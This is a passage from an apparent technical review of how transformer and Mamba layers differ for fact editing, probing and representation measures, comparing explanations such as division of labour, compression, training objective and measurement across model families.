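Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested how much choosing a layer for each fact improves editing. They edited every fact at every layer with a variant of ROME, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 100% in all three models tested, while the single layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 7B and 100% in Gemma 3 12B. Even perfect tracing of each fact could therefore hardly have improved these results. The gap was larger on WikiBio,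 a dataset of biographical text, where the single layer scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each fact scored 89.0%.

When editing a single layer, the choice of layer can matter more. On WikiBio in Gemma 3 12B, editing the layer chosen by tracing gave a rewrite accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 85.4% for the best layer. Datta and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It selects layers where the weight changes that would affect the old answer resemble those that would affect the new one. In GPT-2 XL, the layers it selected raised the overall score by an average of 1.9% over those chosen by tracing. Tracing still beat random selection in their tests, so it has some value as a rough guide.

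Success rates also differ little between methods of choosing layers in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 94.8% for editing the last three layers, 95.2% for editing layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% for choosing layers separately for each input. The last method did worse than the other two on the paper's main test of whether edits generalise.

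The best layer also depends on the purpose of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, Datta and colleagues found that rewrite accuracy was highest at layers 15 to 19, depending on the dataset, but editing the last layer best preserved unrelated facts on all five datasets. Editing a rule may require changing more than one layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tracing effects peak in earlier layers when a prompt gives a rule as a formula or description, and in middle layers when it gives a specific instance. Its method therefore edits several groups of layers.

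## Explanations for the advantage of the middle layers

Edits can succeed at almost any layer, but probes, text embeddings and swaps between prompts often work best in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that early layers work out what the words refer to and late layers choose the next word, so meaning is easiest to read in between. Another is that the middle layers compress the text and discard distracting detail. The training objective could also be the cause, because language models learn to predict the next word and their last layers may specialise in that at the expense of everything else. Finally, part of the pattern could come from the way researchers read the vectors.

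More than one of these can be true, and much of the evidence fits several of them. But each makes a prediction that the others do not:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Division of labour | Skipping a late layer changes the next word but hardly affects how the model processes later tokens |
| Compression | Undoing the compression makes probes in the middle layers worse |
| Training objective | Training the same model on the probe's own task moves the best layer to the end |
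| Measurement | Reading the same layers in a different way moves or flattens the peak |

### Division of labour

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured how the predictions changed. The models could do without most layers, one at a time, and kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

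1. Detokenization. The first layers combine tokens into words and names. Attention goes to nearby tokens more than it does higher up.
2. Feature engineering. Up to about the midpoint, layers build features of the text, such as facts about an entity. The logit lens shows little progress towards the next word.
3. Prediction ensembling. From about the midpoint, many neurons in the MLP sublayers each raise the scores of particular tokens. The share of these "prediction neurons" peaks at about 85% relative depth.
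4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons. They may also remove features that the model no longer needs.

If this is right, a probe for a concept should work best around the end of the second stage. Lad and colleagues took their evidence for this from earlier probing and patching studies. They caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averages over a million tokens may hide patterns specific to certain kinds of token.

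A model can do without any one of its middle layers, even though these layers build the meaning of a text, probably because each contributes a small part and the others can compensate. Hochman and colleagues found similar backup paths for recalled facts. Removing a middle layer still disturbs later layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that this disturbance tended to appear even when they skipped the layer only for tokens that the model had generated itself.

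Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the division more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer and computed, for every layer l above it,

change = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where u(l) is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream and u′(l) is what it adds after the skip. In one version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen point in the text and measured the change only at the tokens after that point. Layers in the first half had a large effect on those later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost none, apart from a few at the very top. Yet the second half mattered as much as the first for the word the model was about to predict.

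A division of labour would produce this pattern. Some decline is unavoidable, because layer 60's output at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in layers 61 to 80, and layer 80's output cannot affect them at all. But this would explain only a gradual decline, and the drop near the midpoint is sharp. Near the same point, each layer's addition becomes smaller relative to the residual stream, and the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction. Most of these results come from only ten school mathematics problems, but Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so averaging cannot have hidden a few large effects in the upper layers.

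The division also seems to stretch in proportion to the model's depth. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the much shallower Qwen2.5 1.5B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They also found that harder problems did not shift the work to later layers, but they measured this with a weighted average of layer numbers, like Diera and Scherp's centre of mass, which could miss a modest shift. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms that Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth regardless of size, type of training or task, though it calls for better-validated measures.

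Meaning and prediction peak at different depths on ARC Easy, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in several models, linear probes trained on the questions to test for meaning did best at 25% to 75% relative depth and worse after that. Accuracy with the logit lens, which tests prediction, barely improved until about halfway through the layers and then rose steeply.

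The probe has an advantage over the lens because it learns from correct answers, while the lens detects an answer only in the output format. But the format probably isn't the only reason the lens's curve rises late. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test in three models with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and got much the same curves.

Multilingual models show a similar division. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which correlations between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then declined. The first and last layers seem to handle what is specific to each language, while the layers between them handle what the languages share. This fits the late switch from English to Japanese answers in Llama 3.2 3B.

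A division of labour explains why probes improve up to the middle layers, but it explains less well why they get worse afterwards. The middle layers' output stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, and in Llama 3.1 8B the probes for truthfulness got almost no worse between layer 10 and layer 28. Lad and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layers delete old features. But Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the stream, and found that layers in much of the first half wrote against the existing vector, which suggests erasing. In the second half, they mostly wrote along it, which suggests strengthening. The comparison is crude, because a layer can strengthen one feature while erasing another, but it doesn't support the idea that the upper half mainly deletes what the lower half built.

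### Compression by a single token

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. A text's vectors hold what a classifier needs along with a lot of incidental detail, and the middle layers, they argue, strike the best balance between keeping information and discarding noise. Their measure of compression is matrix entropy. Stack the vectors of a prompt's tokens as the rows of a matrix X. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ measure how far the tokens, taken together, extend along each of r perpendicular directions. The entropy is

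H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

H reaches its maximum, log r, when all the directions count equally, and is close to zero when one dominates. Two token vectors of length 1 at right angles have an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one vector grows to length 10, the entropy falls to 0.06, although neither vector has changed direction.

In Pythia models, the entropy drops in the middle layers and rises again towards the end, forming the compression valley. The valley deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger models. The best embeddings also tend to come from layers near the middle.

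But a balance between too much and too little compression leaves the right amount undefined, so almost any entropy is consistent with the argument. For example, when Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two LLM2Vec versions of it, the embeddings in both versions were more stable when the text contained small errors, but the entropy was higher in one and lower in the other.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the valley to massive activations on the first token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. They proved that

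σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α measures how closely the other vectors line up with x₀. It is the average of cos²θᵢ, weighted by squared length, where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀. It ranges from 0, when they are all at right angles to x₀, to 1, when they all lie along the same line.

σ₁² is the largest value of ‖Xv‖² over all vectors v of length 1. When v points along x₀, the first token contributes M and the others contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

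All the squared singular values add up to M + R. The leading direction's share of the total is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M / R

The entropy is highest when the other r − 1 directions share the remainder equally, so

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Take r = 100 and α = 0, so that the other tokens give no help by lining up with the first. Without a constraint, the entropy could be as high as log 100 = 4.61 nats. If c = 1, then p = 0.5 and the limit is 0.69 + 0.5 × 4.60 = 2.99. Larger ratios force it down quickly:

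| Norm ratio c | Smallest share of the leading direction | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.99 nats |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.72 nats |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 nats |

In a prompt of 100 tokens where the other 99 vectors are equally long, c = 100 means that the first vector is about 100 times as long as each of the others. In the middle layers of real models, the first vector is often more than 1,000 times as long as the others. In Pythia-410M, the measured entropy in those layers was almost exactly at the theoretical limit.

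To test whether the massive activation causes the valley, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the normalised entropy stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

The change also eliminated the model's attention sinks, which are attention heads that put much of their weight on the first token. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move can place them on a token that contributes almost nothing. In the middle layers of the unmodified model, at least 85% of heads were attention sinks.

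### Can one token help the others?

The theorem and the ablation are good evidence that the first token produces the valley, which makes compression a weaker explanation for why probes work well on the other tokens. At c = 100, the entropy reaches its bound of 0.10 nats only if the other 99 vectors are spread out as evenly as possible. The prompt as a whole is then almost completely compressed, but without the first token its entropy is log 99, or 4.60 nats, which is no compression at all. The low entropy comes from the start token's vector, which carries no information about the text.

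The other tokens could also be compressed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that αR is small compared with M throughout the valley, but M is so large there that αR would be small by comparison even if the other vectors lined up closely with the first. The ablation is more informative because most of the drop in entropy disappeared once the first vector was an ordinary length.

Skean and colleagues' measurements inside the layers also support this. Entropy dropped markedly after the residual connections, where each sublayer's output is added to the stream, but compression was only mild at the other points they measured. These included the normalised copy that attention takes as input, in which the first token's vector is no longer far larger than the others. The sublayers therefore never work with the strongly compressed version of the prompt.

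The depth of the compression does not match the depth where probes work best very well either. In Llama 3 8B, almost every layer has a very large first vector, so the compression starts in the early layers and can hardly explain why a probe for truthfulness does better at layer 14 than at layer 3. Massive activations also appear at the same layer of a given model whatever the input, which would suggest that the same range of layers is best for every concept. In GPT-2 XL, however, Henry found the peaks for negation and credibility in layers far apart.

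Massive activations could still help the other tokens indirectly, through the attention sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models process text in three phases, which they call mix, compress and refine:

| Phase | Relative depth | Attention | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0% to 20% | spread over many tokens | ordinary length |
| Compress | 20% to 85% | mostly on the first token | massive activation |
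| Refine | 85% to 100% | on a few particular positions | closer in length to the others |

On this account, the early layers gather context, and the sinks then stop the mixing before the tokens become too similar. This could well preserve information that a probe needs, but the benefit would come from reduced mixing, and the low entropy would be a side effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead attribute the good embeddings to the compression, arguing that features are easier to separate when they lie in fewer dimensions. Their evidence is that the compression and the good embeddings occur at similar depths.

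If compression or the sinks help probes in the middle layers, those probes should become less accurate when the ablation removes the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the entropy, the sinks and the vector lengths after the ablation, but not probe accuracy. Such a test would also need a control that damages the model's predictions equally without removing the massive activation, because almost any serious damage could make a probe less accurate.

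### Low entropy and high dimension in the same layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite of compression. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe how a set of points varies locally. A piece of string has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even when tangled in a three-dimensional box.

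The estimate uses distances between neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a distance s of a point grows in proportion to sᵈ. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore means multiplying the distance by 2^(1/d). This factor is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten, so the observed ratios of distances can be used to estimate d.

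Cheng and colleagues applied this to five models with 32 layers, using the last token of 20-token passages in samples of 10,000. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the vectors' 4,096 entries. In four of the models, it rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, roughly 20% to 65% relative depth. In OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in all layers, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak must reflect something the models have learned about coherent text.

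Both results can hold because they describe different sets of vectors:

| | Matrix entropy of a prompt | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared | all tokens of one text | the last tokens of 10,000 texts |
| First token | included | left out |
| What is measured | how evenly the tokens extend along all directions | how the number of neighbours grows with distance |
| Value in the middle layers | low | high |

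Making the first token's vector 1,000 times longer reduces the entropy to almost nothing but doesn't affect an estimate that uses only the last tokens. So a model can have one very long, uninformative vector at the start of every prompt while the vectors at the end differ from text to text in dozens of ways.

The second measurement is more relevant to why probes work, because a probe has to tell texts apart. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak approximately marks the border between layers where probes for grammar and meaning perform poorly and layers where they perform fairly well. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments improved at about the same depth. This fits the idea that the middle layers have added many features to the representation of the text but have not yet narrowed them down to a next word. This idea explains where the good range begins better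 than where it ends, since probes can keep working in layers after the peak.

### The training objective

Skean and colleagues argue that the entropy valley in the middle layers comes from autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item from the ones before it. In BERT, which is not autoregressive, entropy stays high in all layers and the other measurements change less with depth than in Pythia. Among vision models, AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, has both an entropy valley and its best accuracy in the middle layers. Four vision models trained with other objectives did best at the last layer.

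This evidence shows that the training objective affects the valley, but the valley is less closely linked to which layer performs best. BERT has little compression, yet its intermediate layers still outperform its last one on the embedding benchmark. Mamba is autoregressive, but its entropy curve is flatter than Pythia's, and its intermediate layers also outperform its last one. Intermediate layers can therefore have an advantage without a deep valley, which counts against compression as a general explanation.

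Autoregressive training may not be necessary for this advantage either. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 vision models and found that intermediate layers can be best in all kinds, depending on the images. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. The stronger the corruption, the earlier the best layer was on average. This suggests a simple reason for the contrast that Skean and colleagues found. Skean's group tested four vision models on ImageNet-1k. One of them, the original Vision Transformer (ViT), had been trained to classify a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k, so its last layer was already suited to the test.

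Odonnat and colleagues then changed the training while keeping the model and the images the same. They trained linear probes on every layer of a 12-layer ViT, fine-tuned the whole model on the same task, and probed it again. The four tasks were classifying flowers, ordinary photographs, photographs with altered contrast, and photographs with speckle noise.

Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on the flowers and the ordinary photographs, while intermediate layers had a growing advantage on the altered photographs. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily with depth on all four tasks. Only the training-objective explanation predicts this result. Alain and Bengio found a similar rise in an image classifier.

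The experiment isolates the effect of the training objective better than a comparison between BERT and Pythia, which differ in many other ways. But it covers one small vision model, and the result is almost inevitable, because fine-tuning trains the last layer to separate the same classes as the probe. The experiment shows that the best layer can depend on how well the training task matches the test task, but not how much of the middle layers' advantage in language models comes from a mismatch.

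The nearest equivalent in language is the retraining behind the LLM2Vec models. It should have made their last layers the best place to read an embedding, but Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers do better in these models too. If the training objective were the whole explanation, the advantage should have largely disappeared.

The training objective may shape what the upper layers do. A model trained to predict every token of a mathematics problem has to predict the question as well as the answer, although the question could be almost anything. Csordás and colleagues trained some small transformers to predict the whole text of such problems and others to predict only the answers. In the few examples they examined, the models that predicted only the answers used more of their layers to work them out. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting unpredictable text takes up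 capacity in the upper layers, which would explain why ordinary language models use half their layers to refine a list of likely next words.

This also shows how the training objective and a division of labour can both explain the advantage. The stages describe what the layers do, and the objective could be the reason they do it. A model trained to classify text would help test whether the order of stages comes from depth itself or from next-word prediction. If it comes from depth, the model should still represent meaning best in its middle layers. If it comes from next-word prediction, the model's best layer should be at the end, as it was in the fine-tuned ViT.

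### Measurement

A curve of accuracy against depth also depends on how researchers compute a score from each layer's vectors. In most models, the vectors grow longer with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen 40% to 60% of the way through the model. These differences in length can distort the curve, and may have done so in the embedding benchmarks.

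The ARC Easy probes may have had this problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained them for one pass through about 2,250 questions, with a fixed learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 16 to 32. If each question counts as one example, a probe gets between 70 and 141 updates. Adam, the optimizer they used, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so no weight can move by much more than 0.07 in total.

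In an early layer where the vectors have small entries, the probe's weights may be too small to separate the answers. In a late layer where the entries are large, each update changes the scores much more, and the probe may not converge. The middle layers would then look best partly because the learning rate suits them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not vary the learning rate or the number of passes, so the size of this effect is unknown. Rescaling the vectors at every layer and training the probes until they stop improving would largely remove this effect.

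Odonnat and colleagues provide a better test in their benchmark results, because they masked special tokens and also read the normalised vectors. This should have removed the advantage if scale and the start token had created it. But when they compared layers using only normalised vectors, an intermediate layer still beat the last one in all nine language models. The choice of reading point changed the size of the gain, as the measurement explanation predicts, but did not remove it.

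Token position is harder to rule out. As the model prepares the next word in the upper layers, other information at the final token may become harder to read. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes, which read the last subject token, lost almost no accuracy in those layers. If this is right, the decline in the upper layers should be steepest when researchers read only the final token and mildest when they read the subject's name. Cheng and colleagues read the last token, and Odonnat and colleagues averaged across tokens. Both found good layers near the middle, but they used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from their results how much position matters.

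The choice of method can change how results vary across the same layers. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared ways of finding and changing concepts at every layer of Pythia-70M and GPT-2. Results by layer varied substantially with both the task and the method, and the layers where detection worked well were often not the ones where interventions did. We would expect methods to differ if measurement affects the results, but differences between tasks measured with the same method must come from the model or the tasks themselves.

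The measurement method cannot explain the layer-skipping results in Llama 3.1 70B, because they involve no trained probe and no averaging over tokens. Skipping a layer in the upper half changed the next word but had almost no effect on later tokens. The change in the layers' role near the midpoint is therefore a property of the model. How high a probe's accuracy rises there, and how far it falls afterwards, depends much more on the measurement method.

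## Differences between model families

Most of the studies so far tested one or two models, and each study used its own method. When one study reports a peak at 31% relative depth in GPT-2 XL and another reports a peak at 50% in Llama, the difference could come from the models or from the measurements. Researchers have to run the same test on several model families to separate the two effects.

### Early attention in Qwen

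In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe and colleagues ran three tests of factual recall on 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They used 100 facts from CounterFact that the models completed correctly, and intervened at the last token of the subject.

The first test was causal tracing of the sublayers' outputs. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring the outputs of early MLP sublayers had the clearest effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, early attention outputs stood out instead. Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly these effects were spread over the layers with the Gini coefficient:

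G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the effect at layer i and L the number of layers. If all layers have the same effect, G is 0. If one layer out of four has the whole effect, G is 6 / 8 = 0.75. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the attention effect was highly concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers.

The second test, severing, is Meng and colleagues' check in which one kind of sublayer keeps its corrupted outputs. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each effect was most concentrated and recorded how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

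| | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the MLP sublayers matter most in all four models, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL.

The third test, knockout, sets a sublayer's output to zero in five neighbouring layers. The score is a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate that also counts words with similar meanings. Knocking out early MLP sublayers lowered the score sharply in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. Knocking out early attention sublayers also lowered it sharply in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

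Choe and colleagues argue that the severing and knockout results disagree because severing may fail to suppress attention. When one route between tokens is blocked, information can take another. They therefore trust the knockout results and conclude that Qwen stores a substantial share of its facts in early attention sublayers.

The two tests may also measure different things. Suppose that early attention copies "Space" to the token "Needle", so that the MLP sublayers above can recognize the Space Needle. A clean vector restored after this copying already contains the full name, so severing attention above it does no harm. A vector restored before the copying recovers little because "Space" is still noisy, so there is little recovery for severing to undo. Knockout prevents the copying, and the MLP sublayers never receive the full name. Both results would then fit a model in which attention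 assembles the name and the MLP sublayers supply the facts.

A follow-up test by Choe and colleagues counts against this explanation. They repeated the tracing with 100 facts whose subjects are single tokens, and early attention still stood out in Qwen, even though there were no separate tokens to combine into a name. Attention may still help the model recognize the subject, since each token also attends to itself, but copying between the subject's tokens can't fully explain this result.

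Meng and colleagues had found the same conflict in GPT-J while developing MEMIT. When they traced 501 facts, the earliest attention sublayers had a strong effect at the last subject token, which they had not seen in GPT-2 XL. Severing attention did not shift the effect curve, but severing the MLP sublayers opened a large gap that shrank after layer 8. They concluded that early attention probably served to recognize the subject's name and was not important for recalling facts about it. Choe and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar pair of results.

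The contrast between families is also less clear in the larger models, which Choe and colleagues cover in an appendix. The four models in the main text have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large shows early attention effects as well. Llama 3.2 3B shows none in tracing, but its score drops clearly when early attention is knocked out. Across the Qwen family, restoring either attention or MLP sublayers had an effect. Park and Jo also traced Qwen2.5 7B and found that the MLP sublayers accounted for most of the early effect at the last subject token.

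The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its larger R1 model, and they mostly behave like the models they came from. The 17 models therefore fall into three families, with eight based on Qwen, five GPT models and four based on Llama.

Choe and colleagues looked for a cause in the width of the MLP sublayers, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the tokenizer, but none of these separates the families. For example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which is between the 336 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and the 1,920 in Qwen2.5 14B. Choe and colleagues suggest editing attention sublayers rather than MLP sublayers in Qwen, but they did not test this, and attention edits had worked poorly in GPT-J.

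### Concept depth in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, using nine yes-or-no tasks. They concluded that models represent simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy in the three models with about 7 billion parameters. The first task is to distinguish true from false statements about where cities are, the second does the same with more varied facts from CounterFact, and StrategyQA consists of questions that take several steps of reasoning.

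| | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, Gemma 7B | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Cities, Llama 2 7B | 93.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Cities, Qwen 7B | 85.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 7B | 69.6 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 77.6 | 72.9 |
| CounterFact, Llama 2 7B | 68.4 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| CounterFact, Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 70.7 |
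| StrategyQA, Gemma 7B | 61.7 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 2 7B | 65.7 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen 7B | 60.5 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |

(The paper's heading for these Qwen figures is "14B", but the 32 layers it lists match the 7B model.)

Probe accuracy rises later on the harder tasks, but it doesn't necessarily peak later. In Llama 2 7B, the probes for CounterFact, StrategyQA and a coin-flip puzzle all did best at 50% depth. The probes for film-review sentiment and hate speech, which Jin and colleagues class as easy tasks, did best at the last layer.

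The claim is also partly circular, because Jin and colleagues counted a task as easy if probes did well on it in early or middle layers. They also measured difficulty independently, by how often Llama 3 8B Instruct answered correctly when asked directly. By that measure, a set of statements about common knowledge was the third hardest, with 56.1% answered correctly, yet they report that models understand it in shallow layers. In Llama 2 7B, the first layer's probe was right on 74.0% of these statements, but its F1 score was only 0.03, so it must have been giving the more common answer almost every time.

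The comparison is more useful as evidence about the middle layers. Among the six depths reported for each model, the CounterFact probes were most accurate at 50% depth in seven of the nine models and at 67% depth in the other two. Accuracy then fell by 5 to 11 percentage points by the last layer.

The families also differ in how early the signal builds up. At 25% depth, the CounterFact probes were right 68% to 70% of the time in the Gemma models and 68% to 76% in the Llama models, but only 52% to 62% in the five Qwen models.

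### Rankings that depend on the processing

*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026) probed four instruction-tuned models for the type of task in a prompt. Some types, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others. This is consistent with the late rise on StrategyQA, because recognizing a logic puzzle is much easier than solving it. Probe accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral 7B, which Bouwens presents as a difference between architectures.

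The study has 215 prompts in 16 categories, or about 13 per category. Setting aside a fifth for testing would leave two or three test prompts per category, so one mistake would change a category's accuracy by 33 to 50 percentage points. Bouwens calculates that the design can reliably detect only rank correlations of about 0.65 or more between models.

The order of the categories also depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations. The standard method scaled every entry of the vectors to the same spread. Rankings from unscaled activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with the standard rankings, and rankings from vectors scaled to the same length had a correlation of 0.101. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers.

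The signal also falls in the late layers of models other than Mistral. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested ten models, including Mistral 24B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained probes to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete people judge a word to be or how early children learn it. After they subtracted the score of a probe trained on shuffled ratings, the last layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the five models that generate text, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the layers.

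Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector from the word alone, from a fixed question about it, and from the average over 50 sentences containing it. The method mattered about as much as the model. Words alone gave peaks in later layers, while words in context gave flatter curves that stayed at 80% to 90% of the maximum through much of the model.

The order in which the properties peaked was more stable. Word frequency peaked early, and properties such as concreteness and emotional tone peaked later. Using the averaged vectors, Tikhomirova and Wulff compared this order between every pair of models. All the rank correlations were above 0.30, and some were above 0.70 between models of the same type. Like Diera and Scherp, they used a centre of mass, but they first subtracted the worst layer's score, which makes the measure much more sensitive to a peak.

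The sharpest contrast between families is between two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) trained probes on both to tell idiomatic sentences from conventional ones. In Llama, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16 of 16. In Gemma, it peaked at 85% at the input layer and fell almost to chance by the last layer. The input layer has not yet combined any words, so the Gemma probe must have relied on which words occur in idioms. Its success there is not evidence that Gemma understands idioms earlier than Llama does.

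### Size and post-training

Jin and colleagues found that larger models reached higher peak accuracy. On CounterFact, peak accuracy rose from 76.6% to 83.5% between the two Gemma models, from 79.7% to 81.2% between the two Llama models, and from 68.0% to 79.1% between the smallest and largest Qwen models. Larger models also did better at 25% depth, so more of the information was available early. The depth at which accuracy peaked changed little with model size.

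*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) found no middle peak in two GPT-2 models. Probes trained to identify the type of task in synthetic prompts improved steadily with depth in the 12-layer GPT-2 and approached 90% accuracy in the final layers of the larger GPT-2 Medium. This may be because a prompt's vocabulary reveals the type of task, much as a news story's vocabulary reveals its topic. The last layer also represents news topics well.

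Instruction tuning seems to leave the layers' roles largely in place. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 models, including six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used probes to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") or its grammatical form. The dictionary form was easiest to decode in the early layers, and the grammatical form was almost equally easy to decode in all layers. Both patterns held before and after tuning. However, these are properties of single words, and the grammatical-form results varied so little across layers that they could hardly reveal a shift.

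The same seems to hold for facts, since DeepSeek's Llama-based and Qwen-based models differed from each other even though DeepSeek had tuned both. More drastic retraining may have a larger effect, since the best layers for editing shifted between Qwen2.5 and Dream.

### Facts in Mamba

Mamba has neither attention nor MLP sublayers. Each layer is a single block with one path that carries information between tokens and another that controls how much of it passes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared the 64-layer Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise.

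As in transformers, restoring the original vector at the last subject token worked in the early to middle layers. Restoring it at the final position had almost no effect up to layer 46 (72% relative depth) and nearly full effect above that. Blocking the subject's information from reaching later tokens did serious damage at layers 43 to 48, while blocking the relation's information did the most damage in the early middle layers. Geva and colleagues found the same order, relation before subject, in GPT models, although the test here blocks the flow to all later tokens and so cannot isolate the final position.

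In Mamba, ROME edits worked over a wide range of early and middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues edited three matrices, and for two of them the scores fell after about layer 43. The subject's information moves to later tokens at roughly that layer, so a later edit to the subject would come too late. Linear maps matched Mamba's output on more than half the subjects for 10 of 26 factual relations, compared with 11 for Pythia.

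In transformers, the MLP outputs matter mainly at the subject and the attention outputs mainly at the final position, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found no part of Mamba's block that had strong effects only at the subject. They suggest that processing text in order is enough to produce the pattern that Mamba and transformers share, because no model can identify the subject before the end of the name.

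### Facts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP sublayer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the experts responsible for individual facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air. They asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and selected experts that the router used more when the model answered correctly than when it failed.

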